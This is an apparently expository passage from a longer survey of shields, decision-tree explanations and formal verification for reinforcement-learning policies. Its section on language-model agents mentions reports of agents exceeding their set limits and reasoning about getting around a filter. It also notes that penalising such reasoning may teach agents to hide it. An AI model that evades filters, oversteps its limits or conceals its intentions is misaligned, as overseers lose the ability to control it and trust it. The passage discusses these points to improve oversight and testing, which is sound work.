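The second kind of tree shows which actions the shield permits. Each leaf of the first tree that contains critical or dangerous states has its own tree of this kind, which the program builds when a user asks about a situation.

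The third kind, the execution tree, shows why the shield blocks a particular action in the current state. It contains runs that begin with the blocked action, continue with the safest available actions and still end in a violation. The program collects these runs from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the threshold.

In the paper's introductory example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a user asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 m. The second shows that only braking is safe when the gap is below 5 m. The third shows that one more step at the same speed would take the car to position 5, from which it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

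Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on Frozen Lake, the grid with holes from the section on copying policies. In their version, each move has a 5% chance of going in a different direction, and the threshold is 0.075. At position (6, 7), the shield blocks the move north because the runs in its execution tree that end in a hole have a total probability of 0.08.

Anyone with the environment model can check that figure by multiplying the probabilities along each run and adding up the results. The true risk may be higher, since the program stops collecting runs once their total probability passes the threshold. But the tree covers only one way of continuing after the blocked move, the one the program computed to be safest. A reader has to repeat that computation, or trust it, to know that every other continuation would also exceed the threshold.

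### What the tree sizes show

The largest test used a simulated highway on which the agent's car must keep a distance of 20 m from other vehicles. The shield permits no risk at all, without a time limit. In another test, an aircraft has to stay near the centreline of a taxiway. The table gives the size of each shield and the number of nodes in its trees:

| Scenario | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second-level trees, on average |
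|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

For three lanes with variable speed, most of the reduction comes from replacing 232,216 entries with a tree of 555 nodes. With the hierarchy, a user reads a first tree of 57 nodes and then a second of about 45. (The paper's appendix lists slightly under 70 and 36 for the same scenario.) In the fixed-speed scenarios, the hierarchy saves almost nothing.

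The whole hierarchy may be larger than the single tree. A binary tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If 12 of these need a second tree of average size, the trees have about 600 nodes in total. The hierarchy is therefore more useful for understanding one situation than for reviewing the whole shield. A second-level tree can also be much larger than average. In the scenario with two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes, while the others are small.

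Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable the trees are only by counting nodes, and they leave a user study to future work. Node counts can mislead because they ignore how complicated each question is. One question in the highway task uses the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, which is calculated from the gap, both cars' speeds and the 20 m margin. Engineers defined such quantities by hand. Rieder and colleagues note that adding another quantity, for special cases of overtaking, would make the largest first tree much smaller but require more knowledge of the task.

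A user study would be fairly easy to score. Experimenters could show people a traffic situation, ask which actions the shield permits, and check their answers against the table. This matters because people in the studies of saliency maps and counterfactuals could feel confident without being accurate.

An outsider also needs an exact statement of the property. For the aircraft, the main text gives the permitted distance from the centreline as 0.8 m, but the appendix gives it as 80 decimetres, or 8 m, and a tree cannot show which one the designers intended.

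Rieder and colleagues believe their method is the first to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees in reinforcement learning. This may be true for shields, but Bastani and colleagues proved safety properties of small decision trees in 2018.

### The shield's reasons and the agent's

The three kinds of tree explain why the shield blocks an action but not why the agent chose it. On the highway, the agent earns extra reward for driving in the leftmost lane. If the shield blocks a lane change, the trees may show that another car is alongside, but not that the agent chose to change lanes for the reward.

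In safe states the shield permits every action, so the trees can't explain the agent's choice there. For example, the network might brake hard on an empty road for no good reason. This doesn't violate a safety property that covers only the distance to other vehicles, so the shield wouldn't prevent it and it wouldn't appear in any tree.

An operator can still learn something about the agent by recording which actions the shield blocks. An agent that often tries to move into an occupied lane probably hasn't learned to avoid other cars, and it would be dangerous without the shield. A low number of blocked actions is weaker evidence, because the agent may not have met many critical situations yet.

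### How permitted risks add up

A threshold of 5% applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the overall probability of an accident to 5%. The risk of an action is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which it doesn't have to do.

Suppose a warehouse robot can cross a hall by a safe route or by a shortcut on which it crashes with probability 5%. Each time the robot reaches the hall, the shield calculates the shortcut's risk by assuming that the robot will take only the safe route afterwards. This gives 5%, so a shield with a 5% threshold permits the shortcut every time. After 20 shortcuts, the probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the shortcut earns more reward, the robot will probably learn to take it, much as agents with an expected-cost limit tend to incur costs up to that limit.

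Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. The threshold of 0.075 in Frozen Lake has the same weakness. It limits the risk of each move in critical states, but the risk of falling into a hole over a whole episode may be higher than 0.075.

A threshold of zero avoids the problem, as long as the calculation has no time limit. If an action has zero risk, every state it can lead to also has zero risk, so another action with zero risk is available there. The same is true at every later step, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state. The highway shield works this way, so its guarantee holds for any number of steps within the model, whatever the network proposes.

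For thresholds above zero, a designer can divide the total permitted added risk among the decisions. If each decision adds at most ε to the smallest achievable risk, then N decisions add at most N · ε. The robot in the first section made 600 decisions in a minute, so to keep the added risk for that minute below 1 in 1,000, each decision could add only about 1 in 600,000. A shield this strict would block nearly every risky action, even for an agent that takes only one risk in the whole run.

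### Keeping the total below a limit

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) studies shields that limit the risk of a whole run. In one example, an agent faces three steps with a 10% risk each, and the limit for the whole run is 20%. The agent can avoid only the first two risks. Taking one of these gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 27.1%. A shield that checks each step separately permits both, because each seems acceptable if the agent acts safely afterwards. To enforce the limit, a shield has to track whether the agent has already taken the first risk.

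Memory alone doesn't let a shield enforce a limit on accident risk without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B. In each room, one action is harmless and the other certainly causes an accident. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always causes an accident. When the robot is in one room, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

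Heck and colleagues prove that the same conflict exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For each such limit, there is a five-state model in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can do both when the limit is zero.

The paper therefore presents shields that guarantee that risk stays within the limit but block some acceptable policies. They start by permitting only the safest actions. A program then adds choices one at a time, each tied to the history that led to it, and computes the highest risk that any permitted policy could reach. It keeps the new choice only if this risk is within the limit. The choices can come from recorded runs (offline) or from the agent's own runs while the shield is in use (online). In the online version, the program must wait until a run ends to update the shield,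 because updating after every step can let an unsafe policy through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself.

In one test, a delivery drone has to avoid obstacles and other drones. The agent was trained only for reward, and the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state was 20%:

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
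| Zero risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Permits a fixed amount of risk above the safest action's | 24.0% | About 100% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The third shield, a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues, did even worse in a power management task. The limit was 1%, but the probability of reaching a bad state was 47.9%, the same as without a shield. The new shields stayed within their limits in every test, apart from small sampling errors in the online results. In several cases, however, they permitted hardly more than the zero-risk shield. They also use more memory than simpler shields, though never more than 500 MB in these tests.

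### Large models and hidden states

The computation has to cover all relevant states of the model, so the model's size is a practical limit. The largest model in Heck and colleagues' tests has 87,000 states. Rieder and colleagues needed up to 50 seconds on a laptop to compute the shield for the three-lane highway. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues still found that researchers had demonstrated such shields mainly in small environments with discrete states.

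Jansen and colleagues computed shields for larger problems by leaving out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, the remaining dots affect the score but not collisions with ghosts. Removing the dots from the model shrinks one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also analysed each ghost separately, looked only ten steps ahead, and estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

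| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without the shield | Games won with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are from the first 300 games of training. A game ends when Pac-Man has collected every dot or a ghost has caught it, so with three ghosts, the shielded agent still lost 93% of its games. In the largest maze, the shield improved the average score, but the agent won no games. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. A position can be safe for the next ten steps and still leave Pac-Man trapped on the twelfth. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and errors in the ghosts' estimated behaviour add up over more steps.

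The Pac-Man shield also permitted more actions whenever the agent stopped making progress. This helps the agent finish its task, but the threshold therefore changes during a run. A safety claim about such a shield would have to give the weakest threshold it can reach.

All these shields receive the full state of the model. To guarantee safety with incomplete observations, a shield must permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with what the agent has observed so far. If an obstacle may be 2 m or 6 m away, the car has to act as if it were 2 m away. The calculation also gets much bigger because it deals with sets of states, and ten states can form 1,023 non-empty sets.

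Jansen and colleagues listed partial observation as future work in 2018, and Rieder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carr and others that extends shields to this setting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles uncertain observations differently. It combines the original policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, instead of dividing actions strictly into safe and unsafe ones. This is a weaker result than a limit on the probability of a violation.

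Other methods deal with environments that lack a complete model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a shield that relies on a learned Markov decision process. Heck and colleagues suggest that such methods could be combined with their own shields to give provable safety, but only if the learned model has a formal guarantee of accuracy.

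## Checking the neural network itself

A shield can keep a system safe even if nobody knows what the network behind it would do. Without a shield, an operator needs a proof about the network itself. Researchers copy networks into trees partly because such proofs seemed infeasible, but Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft covered ACAS Xu networks that nobody can read. Network verifiers have improved a lot since then.

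### Bounds for a network with two neurons

A verifier uses a network's weights without having to interpret them. In the most common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot's network has one input x, an obstacle's distance in metres to the left (negative) or right (positive) of the robot's path. Two neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the network sets the speed to a + b metres per second. The robot therefore drives more slowly when the obstacle is closer to its path.

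The obstacle can be anywhere between x = −1 and x = 1. Interval bound propagation pushes this range through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between 0 and 2. What the verifier can conclude depends on the speed limit:

- If speeds above 2.5 are unsafe, the estimated range misses the unsafe set, and the property is proved.
- If speeds above 1.5 are unsafe, the two overlap and the verifier can't decide yet. It splits the inputs at x = 0. On the left half a is always 0, on the right half b is always 0, and on both halves the speed is at most 1. The property is proved after one split.
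- If speeds above 0.8 are unsafe, no amount of splitting leads to a proof, because the robot really does drive at 0.9 when x is 0.9. Splitting eventually produces a piece in which every speed is too high, and any input in that piece is a counterexample.

The interval method needed a split because it bounds a and b separately, without using the fact that both depend on x. A linear relaxation preserves this dependence by bounding each with a line in x. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the verifier proves that the speed is at most 1 without splitting.

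Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers instead split a neuron into two cases, one where its sum is positive and one where it isn't. In each case the neuron follows a linear formula. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good bounds rule out most of them early. Marzari and colleagues point out that verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

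### What the tools can handle

Three tools illustrate the main approaches. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with splitting. It tightens the bounding lines, uses each split to improve the bounds further, and runs on graphics processors. Marabou uses a constraint solver, as Bastani and colleagues did with Z3 for trees. NNV passes whole sets of inputs through the network layer by layer. It first searches for a counterexample by simulation, then tries rough over-approximations, and computes the exact set only if those fail.

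Marzari and colleagues find that tools based on bound propagation outperform exact solvers as the number of properties to check grows. They tested networks trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as cart-pole and landing a spacecraft. Each property concerns whether sensor noise can change the network's decision at a single step.

An annual competition compares the tools on the same problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight participating teams. A year later there were eleven, with 13 tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first and NNV fifth, while Marabou didn't take part. The problems vary widely:

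| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the tools have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | A Lyapunov condition holds throughout given regions of states |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | A certificate is valid for every state within fixed limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties of single advisories |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its class when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
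| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its class when selected pixels change slightly |

The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but parameter count is a poor measure of how useful a proof is. The properties checked for VGGNet16 cover small changes to particular images. The certificates for the control tasks must hold in every state, which is much closer to a safety claim about a policy.

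ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller verification problems. The first attempts to verify its properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property.

### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers can contain bugs too. An AI coding assistant, which Bak and a colleague used for two months, wrote most of vibecheck, the tool in second place. A "holds" result is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it, but anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once.

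The competition therefore awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It includes 100 problems with known answers, built from logical formulas, and another set in which some violations are deliberately hard to find. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and can return "holds" on that basis. Its developer describes these answers as unsound.

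Rounding causes subtler problems. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges could count both answers as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let such a borderline counterexample overturn a proof. But many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold for the network as it runs. A safety case can reduce these risks by using two independent verifiers and requiring a margin.

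### Following the network through its environment

A multi-step proof has to combine the network's bounds with an environment model, and small errors in the bounds can grow quickly. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and its network shifts it by u metres per step, so its next position is x + u. The car starts within 1 m of the centre, and the verifier has found that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5x.

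If the verifier keeps only the ranges, u lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and the next position lies between −1.6 and 1.6. After ten steps, the estimate extends about 69 m to either side. If the verifier keeps the relation between u and x, the next position is within 0.1 of 0.5x, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. This range is inside the starting range, so the car stays within 1 m of the centre forever.

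The methods that Marzari and colleagues describe for such feedback loops also use linear bounds. Real networks are less linear than this one, so the error still tends to grow with the number of steps, and the verifier has to split the states to control it. CORA, another entrant in the competition, can analyse such loops, for example a car that has to keep a safe distance for a certain time.

With a certificate, a verifier doesn't have to follow a run step by step. The competition's safety certificates are networks that play the same role as the function E in Zhu and colleagues' work. The benchmark's designers merge the certificate, the policy and the environment's equations into one larger network. An ordinary verifier, built to check single decisions, can then prove safety for runs of any length by checking that the certified states are safe and that no single step leads out of them.

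The quadrotor benchmark uses the same idea for stability. It replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, because many verifiers handle ReLU neurons better than sines and cosines. The proof therefore applies to the approximate model of the quadrotor, not to the original equations.

A proof can also fail because the network is safe but too complicated to verify. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) therefore runs a verifier in every training iteration and uses the result to steer training. König and colleagues do something similar with trees, but here the policy remains a network.

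### Mapping the unsafe region

When a proof fails, enumeration methods look for every input that leads to an unsafe action, because a single counterexample doesn't show how widespread the problem is. In the two-neuron network with a limit of 0.8, these are the inputs below −0.8 and above 0.8, a fifth of the range. A developer can collect more training data in those regions or add a shield for those states.

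Exact enumeration is even harder than ordinary verification, so most methods settle for part of the region. Marzari and colleagues compare several on a network for vertical collision avoidance and on one that steers an aircraft into formation:

| Method | Collision avoidance: share of unsafe region found | Time | Formation flying: share found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 s | – | – |
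| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

The two fastest methods use sampling and have an error of at most 0.3% on these tasks. Each of the three fast methods misses at least 9% of the unsafe region, so none shows that the rest of the input range is safe. A shield that covered only the reported part of that region would let the remaining unsafe actions through. To block them all, a developer needs an outer bound, which contains every unsafe input and probably some safe ones.

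You also can't tell from the size of the unsafe region how often the policy will fail, because that depends on how often the policy enters it. Even if a fifth of all states are unsafe, the policy may never reach them, or it may spend most of its time there.

Other verifiers bound the probability of an unsafe action within a region instead of ruling one out. When the environment itself involves chance, this can be the right kind of guarantee. If a robot can slip on a wet floor whatever it does, the strongest true claim about it is a probability. König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for a safety-critical system, which is too strict for such environments. A verifier with a suitable model can compute such a probability exactly, whereas a bound from sampling has a small chance of being wrong.

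### Building only the states the policy visits

Probabilistic model checking can give such exact results for a trained network. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a tool called COOL-MC, which works with the model checker Storm. The user supplies a finite environment model and a property. The tool then proceeds as follows:

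1. Start from the initial state and ask the network for its action.
2. Look up where this action can lead and add only those states to the model. Ignore all other actions.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Pass the finished model to Storm, which computes the probability of the event in the property.

The finished model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them and no actions left to choose. It can be much smaller than the full environment model, which has to include every action in every state.

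The last step amounts to solving equations. Take the robot near the stairwell again. The network drives forward, which brings the robot to a safe corridor with probability 0.9 and to the edge with probability 0.1. At the edge, the network backs up. The robot then falls with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to where it started, from where the network drives forward again. If p is the probability of an eventual fall from the start and q the probability from the edge, then

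p = 0.1 · q and q = 0.2 + 0.8 · p.

The solution is p = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. This is the risk of what the network actually does, while a shield would calculate the risk of the safest possible behaviour.

The tool uses only the network's chosen actions, so the network's size and structure don't matter, as in Bak and Tran's method. But the environment model has to be finite, and even the part that the policy visits can be too large for the computer's memory. The policy must also choose its action from the current state alone. For larger models, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, take the state-grouping method that Jain and colleagues use for tree ensembles and extend it to probabilities.

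Researchers have also applied COOL-MC to more practical problems. *COOL-MC* (2026) uses it to examine a policy for maintaining a network of bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies a policy for treating sepsis, with an environment model built from about 17,000 patient records. Combining the model checker with explanation methods revealed that the policy relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on how the patient's condition was changing, which ordinary evaluation hadn't shown.

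The probabilities in the sepsis study are exact for the model, but the model is estimated from records. The finding about earlier doses comes from the explanation methods and is open to interpretation. Earlier doses partly reflect how ill a patient was, so a policy that uses them isn't necessarily wrong. But the finding gives a doctor a specific concern to investigate before anyone uses the policy.

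### What a graph of neurons adds

Gross and Spieker also try to explain how the network achieves the result that the model checker has proved. They use Storm to find the states relevant to a property, run the network on all of them, and record how strongly each neuron responds. From these responses they build a co-activation graph, in which each neuron is a point and the connection between two neurons shows how closely their responses correlate. They then rank the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm first used for web pages, which ranks a neuron highly if it has strong connections to other highly ranked neurons. A second algorithm looks for groups of closely connected neurons.

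In the main test, a taxi has to take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. Storm proved that the taxi finishes each of its first two jobs with probability 1. The proof for the first job involved 12 states, and the proof for the second involved 206. For the first job, the graph ranked the fuel level, one coordinate of the destination and the number of finished jobs as the most important inputs. For the second, it ranked the passenger's destination and the number of finished jobs highest.

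The team then cut the connections from the highest-ranked inputs and ran the model checker again. The probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, and the probability of finishing one job fell to 0. This is much better evidence than the graph alone because it comes from changing the network and measuring the effect. Gross and Spieker suggest that the altered network chooses at random among four possible destinations, which fits the 0.25 but is still an interpretation.

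The experiment doesn't confirm the whole ranking. The team cut the important inputs together, so the results don't show what each contributes. They report no test of cutting low-ranked inputs for comparison, so cutting almost any input might have broken the policy. The passenger's destination is also constant during the first job, so it gives the taxi no new information. Cutting it may do damage just because the network has never run without it.

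Correlations over 12 states are also weak evidence about individual neurons, since unrelated neurons can easily correlate by chance over so few states. The groups of neurons for the two jobs overlapped by about 97%, so the graph showed hardly any difference between them.

The method was designed to explain safe behaviour, but the property it starts from doesn't have to describe safe behaviour. For a cleaning robot, one of the "safety properties" is that the battery runs out with probability 0.6. Storm verifies that this figure is correct for the model, but a person still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

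Anyone with the network, the environment model and the property can recompute the probability, which doesn't depend on any claim about the graph. They can also recompute the graph, but a correct graph doesn't prove that a particular neuron makes the taxi safe.

### Are trees still easier to verify?

No recent study seems to compare a single readable tree with a network that performs the same task equally well, using the best current verifier for each. The closest is a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, in which ensembles of trees were often orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks they had learned from. The study grouped states the same way for both, but used Veritas to verify the trees and Marabou to verify the networks. A verifier based on bound propagation might narrow the gap if someone adapted it to the study's verification questions.

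Tree verifiers have also become faster. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller use a compressed representation to process huge sets of states at once. For a 20-tree ensemble that stacks six blocks, this cut the verification time from 3,153 seconds to 138. For an unsafe transport policy with 10 trees, it cut the time to find the failure from 1,075 seconds to 2. They took their ensembles from Jain and colleagues' benchmarks and didn't test any networks. The speed comes from the trees' simple thresholds, which a program can use even when there are far too many for a person to follow.

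Making a network easy to verify can lower its performance, as copying it into a small tree often does. One of the competition's benchmarks uses image classifiers trained for verification. Its best network for small pixel changes classifies 85% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks can exceed 95% on the same images. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six such networks ran for 1,000 seconds without producing an answer.

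A proof therefore does not require a readable policy. If a network is small and its inputs are a few measured quantities, it makes sense to try verifying it directly before copying it into a tree and accepting the losses. A tree still has an advantage when the proof fails, because an engineer can find and change the faulty rule, as Bastani and colleagues did in Pong. A network usually has to be trained further before another attempt at a proof.

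### Agents built on language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, including agents that write programs, run commands and use websites. No one seems to have proved a safety property for the behaviour of a complete agent of this kind. Language models have billions of parameters and are transformers, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem. Part of a transformer's computation doesn't reduce to linear formulas when the verifier splits it into cases, and the transformer's input is a history of varying length. The 2026 competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images uses models with only two or three layers, and the tools only have to show that tiny changes to an image don't affect the answer.

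One benchmark in the competition checks small language classifiers, such as one that decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers then rewrite the sentence in many ways, for example by changing letters or words, and draw a box around all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

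This is a real proof, but it covers only a network with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which is a realistic role. The filter's proof does not cover what the larger system does with the messages that get through.

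Faster verifiers wouldn't be enough, because the safety properties are hard to write down. For the robot claim in the first section, the property could be a distance in centimetres. For a programming agent, it might be that the agent never damages anything it wasn't asked to change. Deleting a folder can be what the user wanted or a disaster, depending on its contents and what the user meant, so nobody can list all the texts that count as unsafe. There is also no environment model that predicts how every website, program and person will respond.

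Narrower properties are easier to state, for example that the agent's computer never connects to an address outside an approved list. A program outside the language model can enforce this, and engineers can verify that program without analysing the model. As with a shield, the guarantee holds whatever the agent writes, but it doesn't cover harm the agent does through an approved address. Such gaps matter in practice because developers' own reports from 2026 describe agents that, during tests, went beyond the limits set for them.

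Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, which seems like the most readable kind of explanation. Unlike a saliency map, this text can affect the action, because the model takes it as input when producing what comes next. But it doesn't determine the action the way the path through a decision tree does, because the model also processes the rest of its input and may act on something missing from the text.

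A tester can find out whether a piece of reasoning affects what an agent does by changing it. Suppose an agent writes that a program fails because of a rounding error and then edits line 40. The tester replaces that sentence with one that blames a missing file and lets the agent continue. If the agent still makes the same edit, the stated reason probably didn't lead to it. Atrey and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for saliency maps. Each experiment tests one explanation in one situation.

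An agent's written reasoning is most useful when it reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it will get around a filter, an operator has good grounds to stop it, even without knowing whether it would succeed. Reasoning without such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. This evidence can become weaker still if developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, because the agent may learn to leave out the suspicious sentences without changing its behaviour.

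Developers can still use a worrying sentence in the agent's written reasoning to design a test. They can build many tasks in which a similar filter blocks the agent, run a frozen version of the agent on them, and count how often it tries to get around the filter. The count supports a statistical bound on how often it does so in tasks of that kind, whether or not its written reasons were the real ones.

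## From a proof about a model to a claim about the real system

A proof about a policy shows that the policy has the stated property if certain assumptions hold. A verifier can't check whether those assumptions hold in the real world. A system can therefore be unsafe despite a correct proof if the environment model is wrong, the property leaves out a danger, the system starts in a state the proof doesn't cover, or the deployed software behaves differently from the policy in the proof.

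### When a real step is longer than the model allows

The car in the earlier examples stops when the gap to an obstacle is at most 3 m, and the proof of its safety assumes that it otherwise moves exactly 2 m per step. Suppose the floor slopes and a real step covers 3.5 m. A car that starts 3.2 m away is above the threshold, so it moves and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this car because the car's steps are longer than the proof assumes.

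An engineer can repair the claim by proving it for a range of step lengths. Suppose each step covers at most s, and the car moves only if the gap is above T. The gap after a step is then above T − s, which is at least 0 whenever T ≥ s. The 3 m threshold is therefore safe for all steps up to 3 m. To cover steps of 3.5 m, the threshold has to rise to 3.5 m.

The higher threshold makes the car less useful, because the car may now stop 3.5 m from the obstacle. Suppose the car also has to unload goods at the obstacle with an arm that reaches 3 m. It is guaranteed to stop within reach only if T is at most 3 m, so no threshold satisfies both requirements. The engineer would have to add a slower gear for the last few metres or make sure steps stay below 3 m.

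A wider range also makes verification harder. Two steps of exactly 2 m reduce a 10 m gap to 6 m. If each step can cover 2 to 3.5 m, the remaining gap can be anywhere from 3 to 6 m. With a threshold of 3.5 m, the car stops in part of this range and goes in the rest, so the verifier has to split the set of possible gaps.

### Where the limit comes from

The best source for a limit such as 3 m is physics. If the motor can't drive the car faster than 3 m/s and the car decides once per second, it can't travel more than 3 m between decisions on a level floor.

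Measurements give a weaker limit. If 300 independently measured steps all stay below 3 m, at most about 1% of steps are longer, with 95% confidence. On a trip of 20 steps, the probability of at least one longer step could be as high as 20%. The proof doesn't cover such a trip, so the combined evidence only shows that at most 20% of trips end in a collision. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 6,000 measured steps, or 300 trips, and 300 trips without a collision would support the same limit without the proof.

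The proof is still useful because the measurements describe the car and the floor rather than the policy. If the developers retrain the policy, they can prove the new version safe and reuse the old measurements, provided that it drives on the same floors in the same way, but they would have to restart the count of trips without a collision.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

Few studies have put a verified neural policy on a real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a small racing car through a hallway with a right-angled turn. The car's LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 laser rays, but the verifier could handle only about 40 rays, and most of the networks used 21.

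The property to verify was that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall during a 7-second run. The car could start anywhere within a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway, and the verifier had to split this range into pieces at most half a centimetre wide. For the 21-ray networks that it could verify, each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. About a tenth of that time went into analysing the network, and the rest into the model of the car and its sensor.

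The team used two training algorithms, TD3 and DDPG. The verifier succeeded for 7 of the 12 networks with 21 rays. The team then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12, first with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with the hallway unchanged.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, reflections covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
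| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 not verified, trained with TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 not verified, trained with DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

When a ray hits a reflective surface, the sensor may detect no wall in that direction. The environment model didn't include these faults, which caused crashes even in the covered hallway, where the team couldn't eliminate all reflections. The proved property may also have failed more often than these results show, because the team counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, even if it came within 30 cm of one.

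Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe performance when there are no reflections. Their table doesn't really show this, since unverified networks did just as well in the covered hallway (45 of 50 runs were safe, against 64 of 70 for verified networks). It supports only the weaker conclusion that verified networks were usually safe where the model was roughly right. In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of crashes than verification was.

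The effort a proof took may also be informative. The proofs for the two verified DDPG networks required pieces of 0.2 cm instead of 0.5 cm, which the team says may mean that a network reacts strongly to small input changes. These two networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the unchanged hallway.

The team reproduced the problem in simulation. With five rays missing near the turn, the share of safe runs ranged from 24% to 83% for the four networks they show. The better model exposed the danger, but they couldn't train a network that was robust to the missing rays.

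Later work includes sensor errors in the verification. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform random noise to each ray in its basic model of the same car. Such small noise is quite unlike a reflection, which can make a whole stretch of wall disappear, so *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the reflections with a classifier. A proof based on such a model still depends on how well the model fits hallways where nobody has collected data.

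The studies of shields described earlier tested them only in simulation, so they don't show whether shields would cope better with a faulty sensor.

### Starting states and properties

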